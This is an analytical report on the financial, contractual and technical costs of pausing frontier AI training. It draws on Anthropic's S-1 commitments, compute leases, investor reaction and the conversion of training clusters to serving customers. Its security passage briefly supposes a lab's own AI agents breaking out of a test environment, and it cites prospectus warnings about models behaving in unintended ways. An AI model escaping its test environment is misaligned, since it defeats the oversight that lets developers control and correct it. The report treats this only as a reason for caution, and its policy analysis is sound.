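In a planned pause, a developer can save a checkpoint just before stopping and lose almost no work. If a cluster of 100,000 chips saves every half hour, a sudden stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, worth about $140,000 at $5.50 per chip-hour. Each hour spent getting the cluster running again costs another $550,000. Even a full-day restart would cost $13 million, far less than the $185 million for a two-week pause.

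RL runs are somewhat harder to pause, because the model may be halfway through thousands of tasks. Engineers may have to discard those attempts and reset the simulated workplaces. After a safety incident, however, most of the restart time probably goes to checking that the new safeguards work.

Large training runs often stop for ordinary reasons. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of pre-training on a cluster of about 16,000 H100 chips. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. The unexpected ones came about once every three hours, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

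At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Newer systems may be more reliable, but no laboratory could train at this scale without fast, largely automatic restarts. The technical difficulty of stopping and restarting a run is therefore not a strong argument against a pause.

A two-week pause differs from routine interruptions in its length. Meta's run lost at most about five of its 54 days to all its interruptions, and at that rate it would have taken at least 140 days to lose two weeks. But two weeks is long enough to move other work onto the chips, which a routine stoppage usually isn't.

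A sudden stop can also disturb the electricity grid. The chips in a large run work and idle in sync, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when its chips sat idle during a checkpoint or when a whole job started or stopped. If the 200-megawatt cluster in the example went idle at once, demand would fall by 140 megawatts within seconds. In a planned pause, engineers can avoid this by winding jobs down in stages. In an emergency, they can stop the dangerous job and run meaningless calculations for a while to keep the load steady, which wastes some electricity.

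### Whether idle time is the most expensive state

An idle cluster costs slightly less per day than a busy one because it uses less power. A common argument against pauses, that idle time is the most expensive state for a cluster, is therefore false if taken literally. The argument is really about the value of the computing the company gives up. A company that idles 100,000 B200 chips saves about $270,000 of electricity a day but gives up computing worth $13.2 million at the August market rate.

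Continuing a run that the laboratory will later discard is worse than leaving the chips idle, because the company pays the full power bill and still gets no usable model. If a fault has already ruined a run, another fortnight of training costs $41 million to $107 million in the two cases above, compared with $37 million to $104 million for idle chips. Stopping saves only a little money, but it also lets the company give the chips to someone else.

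Idling saves about 11 cents of electricity per chip-hour. Any other work that is safe to run and worth more than that, after its own extra costs, is better than leaving the chips idle.

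## Contracts, lenders and investors

A laboratory that stops training still owes its suppliers nearly all the money it has promised them. This hardly matters over two weeks to a company with more than $100 billion in cash, but it matters a great deal over a year because Anthropic has signed contracts for more capacity than its current revenue can pay for.

### How take-or-pay contracts and leases work

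Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer must pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less. Suppose a laboratory has promised a cloud company $1 billion a month for five years. If it stops half its jobs in March, it still owes $1 billion for that month. Some contracts set the minimum over the whole term instead of month by month, so a laboratory that pauses in March can make up the usage in the summer.

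An equipment lease has much the same effect. The supplier or a finance company buys the chips, and the laboratory rents them for a fixed number of years. The rent doesn't depend on how much the laboratory uses them.

Suppliers want these terms because they have to pay for chips and buildings before the customer pays them, and they often borrow to do it. A contract that the customer could leave at any time would be poor security for a loan.

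The table shows the largest contracts that Anthropic described in its S-1 of October 26, with amounts and exit terms from Tom's Hardware. The yearly averages for the first five add up to $103 billion, which is the site's estimate of the annual cost of these deals once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
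| Broadcom (leases of Google's AI chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five years | $32 billion | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion at full delivery | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | $16 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | $11 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
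| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7 billion | On serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Not in the estimate | On serious breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Not in the estimate | On serious breach or missed delivery; most of it also lapses if Lambda cannot lease its site in time |

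A voluntary pause would not release Anthropic from most of these contracts. The main exception is the one with SpaceXAI. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which described the original deal in May as $1.25 billion a month, with either party free to leave on 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either company can now use that right only after initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceXAI also trains its own models, so if Anthropic gave up the capacity during a pause, a competitor could use it, and Anthropic might not get it back.

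A pause could also save money on expensive short-term agreements, which made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the September quarter. A company that paused some training could let these agreements expire and move the work to chips it has to pay for anyway. Anthropic has not published when its agreements expire, so it is unclear how soon it could do this.

By contrast, a new data centre that opens during a pause raises Anthropic's costs even though training has stopped. The company records the expense as suppliers make compute available, whether or not it has work ready for the chips.

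### What the published totals count

In autumn 2026, press reports put Anthropic's total commitments at between about $450 billion and more than $900 billion. Most of the difference comes from which contracts each total includes and when it was calculated.

The two lowest figures come from the Wall Street Journal. The newsletter thezvi quotes the Journal's report on a draft prospectus, which put cloud agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites a later Journal figure of $475 billion. The six cloud contracts in the table add up to almost exactly that amount, excluding Broadcom's leases. Reuters worked from an earlier confidential prospectus and reported at least $518 billion of spending over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*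 (2026).

Forlini's headline figure of up to $567 billion is harder to explain. The amounts for Broadcom, Google, Amazon and later deals for Google's chips, plus the $31 billion that the draft gave for Microsoft, total between $542 billion and $567 billion. If the figure was calculated this way, it leaves out SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda.

Anthropic left its own total blank in October and filled it in a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from which Rijo takes a figure of $895.4 billion. By November 10 the total had risen to $900.9 billion.

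| Total | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements in a draft prospectus | thezvi |
| $475 billion | Cloud agreements in the public S-1 | The New Republic |
| At least $518 billion | Expected infrastructure spending over ten years | IBTimes UK |
| $542–567 billion | Probably four named suppliers and later deals for Google's chips | Forlini gives the upper end |
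| $782–807 billion | Every deal with an amount in the S-1, including estimates and upper limits | Tom's Hardware |
| $900.9 billion | All signed purchase commitments and leases | Observer |

The last two figures overlap only partly. The $782–807 billion includes $125–150 billion for later deals on Google's chips and at least $20 billion for AMD chips, neither of which has a fixed price. Anthropic leaves deals without a fixed price out of its own total, and National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts them at another $150–175 billion.

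The $900.9 billion includes contracts that the S-1 doesn't describe individually. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) reports that by November 10, Google's minimum had grown to $121.3 billion and Microsoft's to $47.2 billion. With those increases, the seven contracts in the first table total about $646 billion, which leaves about $255 billion unexplained. Some of the remaining contracts must be very long, because Anthropic expects payments as late as 2045 and none of the contracts with a stated end date runs past 2036.

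Readers of the filing could also mistake a smaller figure for the total. National Law Review notes that the table of contractual obligations in the amended S-1 shows only $320.0 billion, nearly all of it purchase commitments. The rest of the $895.4 billion is probably in leases that have not begun and contracts that Anthropic signed after September.

According to Reuters, Anthropic owes about 80% of the $518 billion, or some $414 billion, even if it uses nothing. Nobody has published a similar share for the newer total of $900.9 billion, but the contracts give a minimum. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $279 billion regardless of use, and Broadcom's leases bring this to $440 billion, roughly half of the total. Nscale and Lambda would add up to $86 billion if they deliver on time. SpaceXAI's contract, the one that Anthropic can clearly leave, is only 13% of the total.

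OpenAI has reportedly planned $856 billion of compute spending, about 17 times the $50 billion it has committed to for 2026. Anthropic's total is similar but may be more binding, because it consists of signed contracts, while OpenAI's plan may include spending it can still cancel. OpenAI hasn't published the terms that would show how much of its plan is fixed.

Of the $900.9 billion Anthropic owes, about $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. For a pause, the yearly payments matter more than the total.

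### The lenders behind the chips

Anthropic has little ordinary debt. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts Anthropic's total debt at $6.2 billion, all in notes issued to Amazon that can convert into shares. Other companies carry much of the debt that pays for Anthropic's computing.

According to Augment Pulse, for example, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company created solely to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent would repay the lenders, and Broadcom would cover part of the loss if the chips were worth less than expected at the end of the deal. When Augment Pulse described the deal, nobody had publicly confirmed that it had closed.

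Lenders in a deal like this have little reason to object to a short pause, since the rent arrives on schedule whether the chips are training a model or sitting idle. They would worry about a pause long enough to threaten the rent. Even then, suppliers might prefer to renegotiate, because a default by Anthropic would leave them with a very large number of chips to rent out at once.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic more directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover chip rent at 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic drew all $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. This makes a pause easier to afford at the time, because Anthropic pays out less cash, but the debt keeps growing while the next model is late. Two weeks' interest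 on the full $42 billion is about $145 million.

Google's funding of Anthropic is more sensitive to delay, because the same exhibits allow Google to tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets. If a pause made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose financing as well as sales.

The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that some of its suppliers depend on outside lenders, and that capacity may arrive late or cost more if those lenders stop providing money. A long pause by a customer of Anthropic's size could make them more cautious. thezvi rates Anthropic's own bonds BB+, one notch below investment grade.

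### Two weeks, three months and a year

On September 30, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. The total, about $132 billion, equaled 93% of the $141.1 billion it had raised since it was founded. It could also draw on a $14.8 billion credit line.

The next table compares the $132 billion with three lengths of pause, on these assumptions:

- Suppliers have delivered the five largest deals, and Anthropic pays $103 billion a year for them.
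- Its other costs are $22 billion a year. This is roughly the September quarter's operating costs without compute and a $2 billion non-cash donation charge, multiplied by four.
- Revenue is $81 billion a year, the annual rate that Anthropic reported for October 31.
- All training stops, Anthropic does not cancel any contracts, and the freed chips earn nothing.
- Either all customers stay, or revenue falls by half for the whole pause.

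| | Two weeks | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for compute | $4.0 billion | $25.8 billion | $103 billion |
| Other costs | $0.8 billion | $5.5 billion | $22 billion |
| Revenue if all customers stay | $3.1 billion | $20.3 billion | $81 billion |
| Shortfall if all customers stay | $1.7 billion | $11 billion | $44 billion |
| Shortfall if revenue falls by half | $3.2 billion | $21 billion | $85 billion |
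| Share of the $132 billion | 1–2% | 8–16% | 33–64% |

A two-week pause would cost little even in the bad case, which assumes that half of a company's customers leave. That assumption is far too harsh for a pause they might not notice. A three-month pause would hurt but would still leave at least $110 billion in reserves. A year would use up between a third and nearly two thirds of the reserves, and a second year in the bad case would exhaust them.

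Most of this shortfall would exist without a pause. If Anthropic kept training and its revenue stayed at $81 billion, it would be short by the same $44 billion a year. The company signed these contracts because it expects to grow, and its annual revenue rate rose by $10 billion in October alone. A long pause puts at risk the growth that is meant to cover these contracts, since some of that growth depends on new models.

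The $103 billion estimate is also too high in some respects and too low in others. Tom's Hardware spread each contract except SpaceXAI's evenly over its term, although payments will start lower and rise. It left out all the smaller deals and the interest on the Broadcom leases. The $22 billion includes pay in shares, which costs no cash, and some partner fees that would fall with revenue.

The option to leave SpaceXAI with 90 days' notice makes the longest pause, one year, more manageable. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of the pause, after the initial periods had ended, it would save nine months of payments, or about $28 billion. If all customers stayed, this would cut the year's shortfall from $44 billion to about $16 billion. The option would save nothing in a two-week pause and almost nothing in a three-month one.

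Anthropic now has more money than the table assumes. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the company sold 956.4 million new shares at $83 in November and business partners bought another $26 billion privately. These sales raised about $105 billion for Anthropic before fees. Adding this to the September figure would give about $237 billion, nearly three times the amount needed to cover the bad year.

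On these numbers, Anthropic can easily pay for a two-week pause and could survive a year-long one. But investors bought those shares to fund growth, and they would be unhappy to see a third of the money spent on rent for idle chips. The fixed contracts therefore discourage long pauses well before Anthropic would run out of cash.

Reported profit would show the effect sooner. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software founder interviewed by Observer, calculates that roughly 4% more revenue would have removed the loss. By the same arithmetic, losing 4% of revenue would have doubled it. A fairly small delay can move a company this close to break-even from profit to loss, even if it has a large bank balance.

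### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The S-1 warns that training pauses could cause Anthropic to lose revenue and fall behind competitors, but it devotes far more space to what could happen if safety fails.

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. The first is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a warning that the models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation and damage to Anthropic's reputation. A serious accident at another laboratory could have similar effects. According to The New Republic, Anthropic also says it may have to withdraw or retrain a model already in use "at significant expense".

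Insurance may not cover the worst AI accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to pay for a catastrophic one. Shareholders would then bear the loss up to the value of their shares, and the victims would bear whatever the company couldn't pay. Even a purely selfish investor therefore has some reason to want a pause when the danger is serious, though the limit on shareholders' losses makes that reason weaker than the public's.

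The amended S-1 added that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo explains that meeting this definition could trigger additional safety rules. Investors therefore had notice, before they bought, that more safety work and possibly more delay might come soon.

Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic is with investors. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) finds it remarkable how hard the company tries to warn them that what it is doing is dangerous. In thezvi's reading, the S-1 plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and its wording suggests that the company will not slow down in general unless the whole industry does. On the same reading, the business plan is built around AI that improves AI, and the S-1 warns that Anthropic will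 lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Both can be right, because a prospectus serves two purposes. Lawyers want it to mention every risk, since investors can sue over omissions. The banks selling the shares want it to describe an attractive business. Neither purpose requires Anthropic to say how long a pause it would accept, and the S-1 doesn't include a figure.

### How investors reacted

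Investors knew about the delay to Anthropic's next base model when they bought shares, because the S-1 had disclosed it more than three weeks earlier. They still wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz. Anthropic had marketed the shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at $1.5 trillion.

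This is reasonable evidence that a delay of a month or so does not deter investors, though the price might have been higher without it. The $1.5 trillion was below the $2 trillion that people had discussed some months earlier, but AI shares in general had also fallen since then.

The shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, and had fallen 15% to $82.79, just below the offer price, by the close on November 25. No news about a pause explains the fall. The Business Times lists other worries in the market at the time of the sale, including high valuations, the cost of data centres and the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. With swings like these, the reaction to a two-week pause would have to be very large to stand out.

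AI shares also fell in September, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but that fall is poor evidence of what a pause at one laboratory would cost. If every laboratory slowed down, Nvidia and the cloud companies would sell less, so their shares could reasonably fall. During a two-week pause at Anthropic alone, its rivals would keep buying chips and Anthropic would keep paying for its own.

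Some investors may see caution as good for business. Walter told Observer that companies making important decisions with AI need systems they can trust, which makes responsible development "commercially valuable". He also said that Anthropic would have to show investors that safety doesn't slow its growth, and that it could not fall too far behind. A short pause is consistent with both points. A bank that uses Claude may well prefer a supplier that pauses training for two weeks to check a fault, but it will not wait a year for a better model if OpenAI already sells one.

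OpenAI faces less of this pressure for now because it has no public shareholders and no daily share price that would react to a pause. According to Tom's Hardware, it had filed confidentially for a listing before its chief executive, Sam Altman, said amid widespread fears of an AI bubble that the listing would not come in 2026. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz also report that OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027. But it still has to raise money for its compute plan, and private investors can demand more information than the public gets.

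### Who can decide to pause

The directors of an ordinary American company could defend a two-week pause as a way to avoid an accident, a lawsuit or the loss of a big customer, and courts rarely second-guess honest, informed business decisions. A pause that mainly protects the public, at a cost shareholders will never recover, is harder to defend.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that exists both to make money and to serve a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A shareholder who sued over an expensive pause would have to show more than a financial loss.

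The law permits such a pause but doesn't require it. Directors who weigh the same interests and continue training are in nearly as strong a legal position, and members of the public whom that choice might harm generally can't sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

Control of the votes matters more in practice. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and Mint reports that any four of them can decide an ordinary question. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. Public shareholders who dislike a pause can complain or sell, but they can't replace the management.

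The same arrangement protects founders who decide against a pause. The trust is supposed to be a check on them, but thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion from before the S-1, is harsher. It argues that the trust and the board are weak, and that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its safety procedures do. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against that, though they were short and Anthropic could afford them.

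Founder control doesn't remove the pressure of the share price either. The founders sold about $2 billion of shares in the offering and still hold far more, and employees own shares too. If the price fell sharply, Anthropic would have to sell more of the company to raise the same amount of money, and some of its staff might leave for a competitor. The founders can ignore their shareholders for a few weeks with little harm, but with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, they may need to raise money from investors again.

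## Moving training compute to customers

A laboratory that pauses training still owes rent on its chips, and the obvious way to recover some of that money is to use the chips to serve customers. During a two-week pause, this works only if engineers can convert a training cluster to serving within a day or two and customers will pay for the extra output.

### Breaking up a training cluster

In pre-training, each chip in the cluster processes part of a batch of data, and all the chips then exchange results before any of them can start the next step. Inference needs much less coordination, because a laboratory runs many copies of the finished model and each copy answers its own requests without contacting the others.

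Engineers first drain the cluster, which means clearing its current work. A single large run needs only a final checkpoint. Hundreds of small experiments take longer because engineers must either wait for each to finish or stop it and lose some results.

Next they decide how many chips each copy of the model needs, which depends mainly on memory. A common rule of thumb for training is 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its latest correction and the statistics that the training software keeps. Serving takes only one or two. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes to train but only one or two to serve. A server with eight H100 chips has 0.64 terabytes, so even at one byte per parameter, each copy would need two servers. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, didn't fit on one eight-chip server at two bytes per parameter,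 so Meta served it from two.

The rest of the memory holds a cache for each conversation, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. Long documents and coding sessions fill this cache quickly, so a server whose memory barely fits the model can serve only a few people at once.

For this reason, some companies spread each copy over far more chips than the minimum. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses groups of 32 chips to read customers' requests and groups of 144 to write the answers, according to its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). Such groups need fast links between servers, which training clusters already have. Converge Digest describes Amazon's Trainium2 systems as units of 64 chips that share 6 terabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model and several terabytes of cache. A converted training cluster is therefore technically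 good at inference, although its owner has paid to link tens of thousands of chips together, which inference doesn't require.

Loading the model onto the servers should take less than two hours. If 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers and each server needs its own one-terabyte copy, the servers must load 12,500 terabytes. The storage system that Meta used for Llama 3 could sustain 2 terabytes per second, so loading every copy from a similar system would take about an hour and three quarters. It should take only minutes if the servers pass copies to one another over the training network.

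Adapting software can take much longer. Code that runs a model efficiently on Nvidia's chips doesn't run on Google's or Amazon's, so a laboratory that trains on one type of chip and serves customers on another may need months to adapt its code. Anthropic has already done much of this work, because it runs its jobs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

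### Connections, distance and stolen weights

Engineers test the new servers, then connect them to the system that distributes customers' requests. Sending text to customers doesn't take much bandwidth. If each of 100,000 chips produced 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, the text would total about 3 gigabits per second, which a large data centre's outside connection can easily carry. Incoming documents and images would add considerably more.

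Distance adds little delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 4,000 kilometres away adds at least 40 milliseconds to each exchange, while the answer often takes seconds. Contracts and data laws can restrict the choice of data centre more than delay does. Free chips in Texas can't serve a German bank whose contract keeps its data in Europe.

Security may be the hardest part of the conversion. A laboratory can close off a training cluster from most outside traffic, but a serving cluster has to accept requests from strangers. A converted server may also hold a complete model, whereas a large training run spreads the weights over many machines. Before loading the model, the security team would have to check who can log in, how the server encrypts the weights, and whether one customer's data could reach another. If the company paused because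 it feared theft or because its own agents had broken out of a test environment, hurrying these checks would be reckless.

### RL clusters and documented switches

RL clusters are easier to convert because most of their work is already inference. The documentation for OpenRLHF, an open-source program for RL training, estimates that generating the model's attempts at its tasks takes about 80% of training time. An RL cluster therefore already has working inference software and a copy of the model in the right format.

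In some systems, the same chips alternate between training and inference. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) that its chips took less than a minute to switch from training to inference and about ten seconds to switch back. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that loading a full set of new parameters into the inference software took less than 30 seconds for the company's later trillion-parameter model. These times exclude customer connections and security checks, but they show that the chips themselves can switch quickly.

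An RL cluster still needs some adjustment before it can serve the public. In training, it doesn't matter much whether an attempt takes two minutes or three, so engineers process very large batches to get the most text out of each chip. Customers expect the first words within seconds, so each chip has to handle fewer requests at once and the cluster produces less text.

DeepSeek uses all its available servers for customer inference during the day, when demand is high, and returns some to research and training each night. DeepSeek didn't give an exact time for the changeover, but because it happens daily, it can't take more than a few hours. Over one 24-hour period in February 2025, the service used an average of about 227 servers of eight chips each. At its peak it used 278 servers, or about 2,200 chips, which is far fewer than a frontier training cluster has.

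OpenAI has moved compute the same way at short notice. After it added a popular image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, Sam Altman said the company had borrowed compute from research to keep up with demand.

None of these cases involved a very large pre-training cluster or began with a safety incident. A reasonable guess is that a company already serving customers from the same site on the same chips would need a day or two to convert, and perhaps another day to change back. A company that has to secure a new site or adapt its software could easily need longer than the pause lasts.

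### A fungible pool with some exceptions

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool," and CNN Chile reports that the company assigns capacity to wherever it is most productive. This suggests that redeployment is easy, but Anthropic's warning about poorly suited leased infrastructure suggests that it is not.

These statements can both be true, because the first describes how Anthropic uses a mixed set of chips now and the second describes a risk in contracts that run into the 2030s. A good site for training the next model may be too far from certain customers or have the wrong kind of chip by 2032. The first statement is more relevant to a two-week pause.

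Gan uses the two statements as opposite ends of a range. At one end, customers can use all the compute freed from research as soon as the frontier model is finished, and at the other they can use none of it. He also tests a gradual version in which their use expands over 6 to 24 months. His model concerns the end of a long period of rapid AI progress, so none of these cases describes a short pause. Still, the gradual version illustrates that customers may take much longer to adapt than it takes to reassign the chips.

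### How much unmet demand there is

Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds its available compute. It has a reason to tell investors this, but it also pays extra for short-term compute, which it would have little reason to do if it had spare chips. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes the company as expecting its use of such compute to keep increasing in the near term. Some of this compute may go to research, however, so the spending doesn't prove that customers want all of it.

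Other evidence suggests that demand has limits. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the June quarter to 47% in the September quarter, according to Nolan. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and its other products is nearing saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown to a period when Claude models were weaker relative to competitors, and expected growth to recover with the newer Opus 5.5. If so, extra compute would have sold better in November than in August.

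Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that many large companies still use AI for basic tasks that older models can handle, and lack the systems to run more consequential ones. A two-week pause won't solve this longer-term problem, so most of the extra sales would have to come from existing customers who are hitting their usage limits.

Moving training compute to customers is hard because there is so much of it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. If a pause freed a tenth of the latter, serving capacity would increase by about 25%. At the September quarter's growth rate, demand would grow that much in roughly seven weeks. A company whose customers want much more than it can sell might fill the new capacity at once. If a pause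 freed all $5.93 billion of compute, serving capacity would more than triple, and no plausible amount of unmet demand could fill it at current prices.

### The 15% break-even

Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue in that half-year and spent $2.38 billion on serving, which is $6.84 of revenue per dollar of serving costs. If compute moved from training earned 15% of that average, it would bring in about $1.03 per dollar and cover its cost.

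The 15% threshold is based on the assumption that a dollar's worth of converted training compute can do as much serving as a dollar's worth of ordinary serving compute. If the converted chips were half as productive, because they were older or too specialized for training, the threshold would double to about 29%. But the $2.38 billion is an upper limit. If the true figure were lower, the average would be higher and the threshold lower.

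Selling more also costs more, because Amazon and other partners take a share of what they sell for Anthropic, and Anthropic spends money on marketing. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each revenue dollar after serving costs, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. If those 19 cents also came out of every extra dollar of sales, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 18%. The higher threshold is probably too strict for a short pause, because partner fees grow with sales but most marketing spending doesn't.

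Converting the cluster and changing it back also takes time. If it takes two of the 14 days, the threshold rises to 21%. The next table applies these assumptions to a two-week pause that frees $100 million worth of compute.

| Revenue per compute dollar, compared with the average | Revenue | Left after partner fees and marketing | Result after the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $440 million | $354 million | $254 million gain |
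| 25% | $147 million | $118 million | $18 million gain |
| 15% | $88 million | $71 million | $29 million loss |
| 9% | $53 million | $43 million | $57 million loss |
| No extra sales | 0 | 0 | $100 million loss |

The last column leaves out delay, restart costs and the effect of falling behind competitors. Even the 9% case is far better than leaving the chips idle, which would save only about $2 million in electricity.

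### Why extra compute earns less than the average

A laboratory short of compute has normally served its best-paying customers first, so the requests it turns away are more likely to come from people on cheap plans or companies with less urgent work. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so raising their limits for two weeks makes them happier but brings in no immediate revenue. Demand also varies during the day, and a server that is busy at noon may be mostly idle at 3 a.m.

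DeepSeek's accounts show how misleading the average can be. The company estimated that its hardware cost $87,072 over the same 24 hours, assuming rent of $2 per chip-hour. If it had charged the full price of its more expensive model for all the text it processed, it would have earned $562,027, or $6.45 per dollar of compute. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower because its other model was cheaper, much of the use was free and it offered discounts at night.

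Unless customers are already waiting, a laboratory has to lower its prices to sell more. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a single price for everyone, each additional unit brings in

*extra revenue = price × (1 − 1 ÷ elasticity)*

Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model tokens is just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 10% price cut would raise sales by about 12% but revenue by only about 1%, because existing customers would pay less too. On average, each extra unit sold would add 9% of the old price to revenue, which is below the 15% needed to break even. Breaking even would require an elasticity of nearly 1.2.

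The calculation therefore depends on unmet demand. If customers are already waiting at today's price, the first extra chips can sell at nearly that price, and it is easy to break even. Once those customers are served, the laboratory must cut prices to sell more, and at an elasticity of 1.1 the further sales no longer cover their cost. A laboratory could thus recover the cost of its compute in a small pause but not in a large one.

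The 9% estimate is somewhat pessimistic. A laboratory can offer discounts only at night or only for jobs that can wait, without changing its normal prices. It may also win customers from rivals, which would make its sales respond more strongly to price than the market's do. Gan notes that demand may also respond more over a longer period, but that helps little within two weeks.

Temporary capacity has another drawback. A business that builds a product on higher usage limits will be unhappy to lose them two weeks later. The laboratory can avoid this by selling the capacity for one-off jobs, such as sorting a company's old documents, but those jobs are likely to pay less.

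### Why a profitable switch does not make a pause free

In the best case in the table, moving chips to customers brings in $254 million more than the cost of the chips. If this were typical, Anthropic could make more money right away by always giving customers a larger share of its compute. It may have two reasons not to do this.

One explanation is that the next unit of compute may earn much less from customers than 75% of what the average unit earns. The other is that Anthropic may expect research to be worth even more in the long run. Gan favours the second explanation. He notes that the company calls itself "first and foremost a research lab", and infers that, to keep compute in research, it sells less inference than customers would buy.

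In either case, the $254 million can't be taken as the profit from a pause. If Anthropic is right about the value of its research, a pause gives up research worth more than those sales, and the cost of delay should include that loss. If extra compute earns little from customers, the 75% case is too optimistic. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth, because Anthropic doesn't publish what its latest chips earned or what it expects from its research.

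### Revenue per dollar of all compute

Anthropic itself reports a much lower ratio than $6.84. That ratio divides revenue by spending on all compute, including training and research, and it rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the June quarter of 2026. In the September quarter, it was about $1.71, based on $16.96 billion in revenue and $9.9 billion in compute spending.

Chips that have already moved from training to customers should be compared with other chips that serve customers. Using $2.08 as the average would be a mistake, because the ratio counts a share of the research that produced the model as a cost of each sale. It would imply that converted chips have to earn 48% of that average to break even.

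The lower ratio helps judge whether a laboratory's sales can pay for its whole compute bill, but it is little help in assessing a two-week switch. Stopping training today doesn't reduce today's revenue, so a laboratory could raise the ratio for a while by moving all its compute to customers. The ratio would then fall as the laboratory's models became outdated.

Comparing the increases in revenue and compute spending gives a rough idea of how much revenue additional compute brings in. From the June quarter to the September quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, or about $1.24 of revenue for each extra compute dollar. If 27% of the additional spending went to serving paying customers, as in the first half, revenue rose by about $4.60 for each extra dollar spent serving them, two thirds of the average. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that more chips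 caused the growth. New models and new customers also contributed, while price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

### When the freed chips have less to do

A laboratory that pauses training because it found a dangerous fault in a new model can't use the freed chips to sell that model more widely, even if that would pay best. It has to run older models on them, and customers may not want much more of those, especially if a rival has just released a better one. Older models can also need more compute for the same work. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because of a lower price and partly because of greater efficiency. A company that had to return to the older version would lose the efficiency gain.

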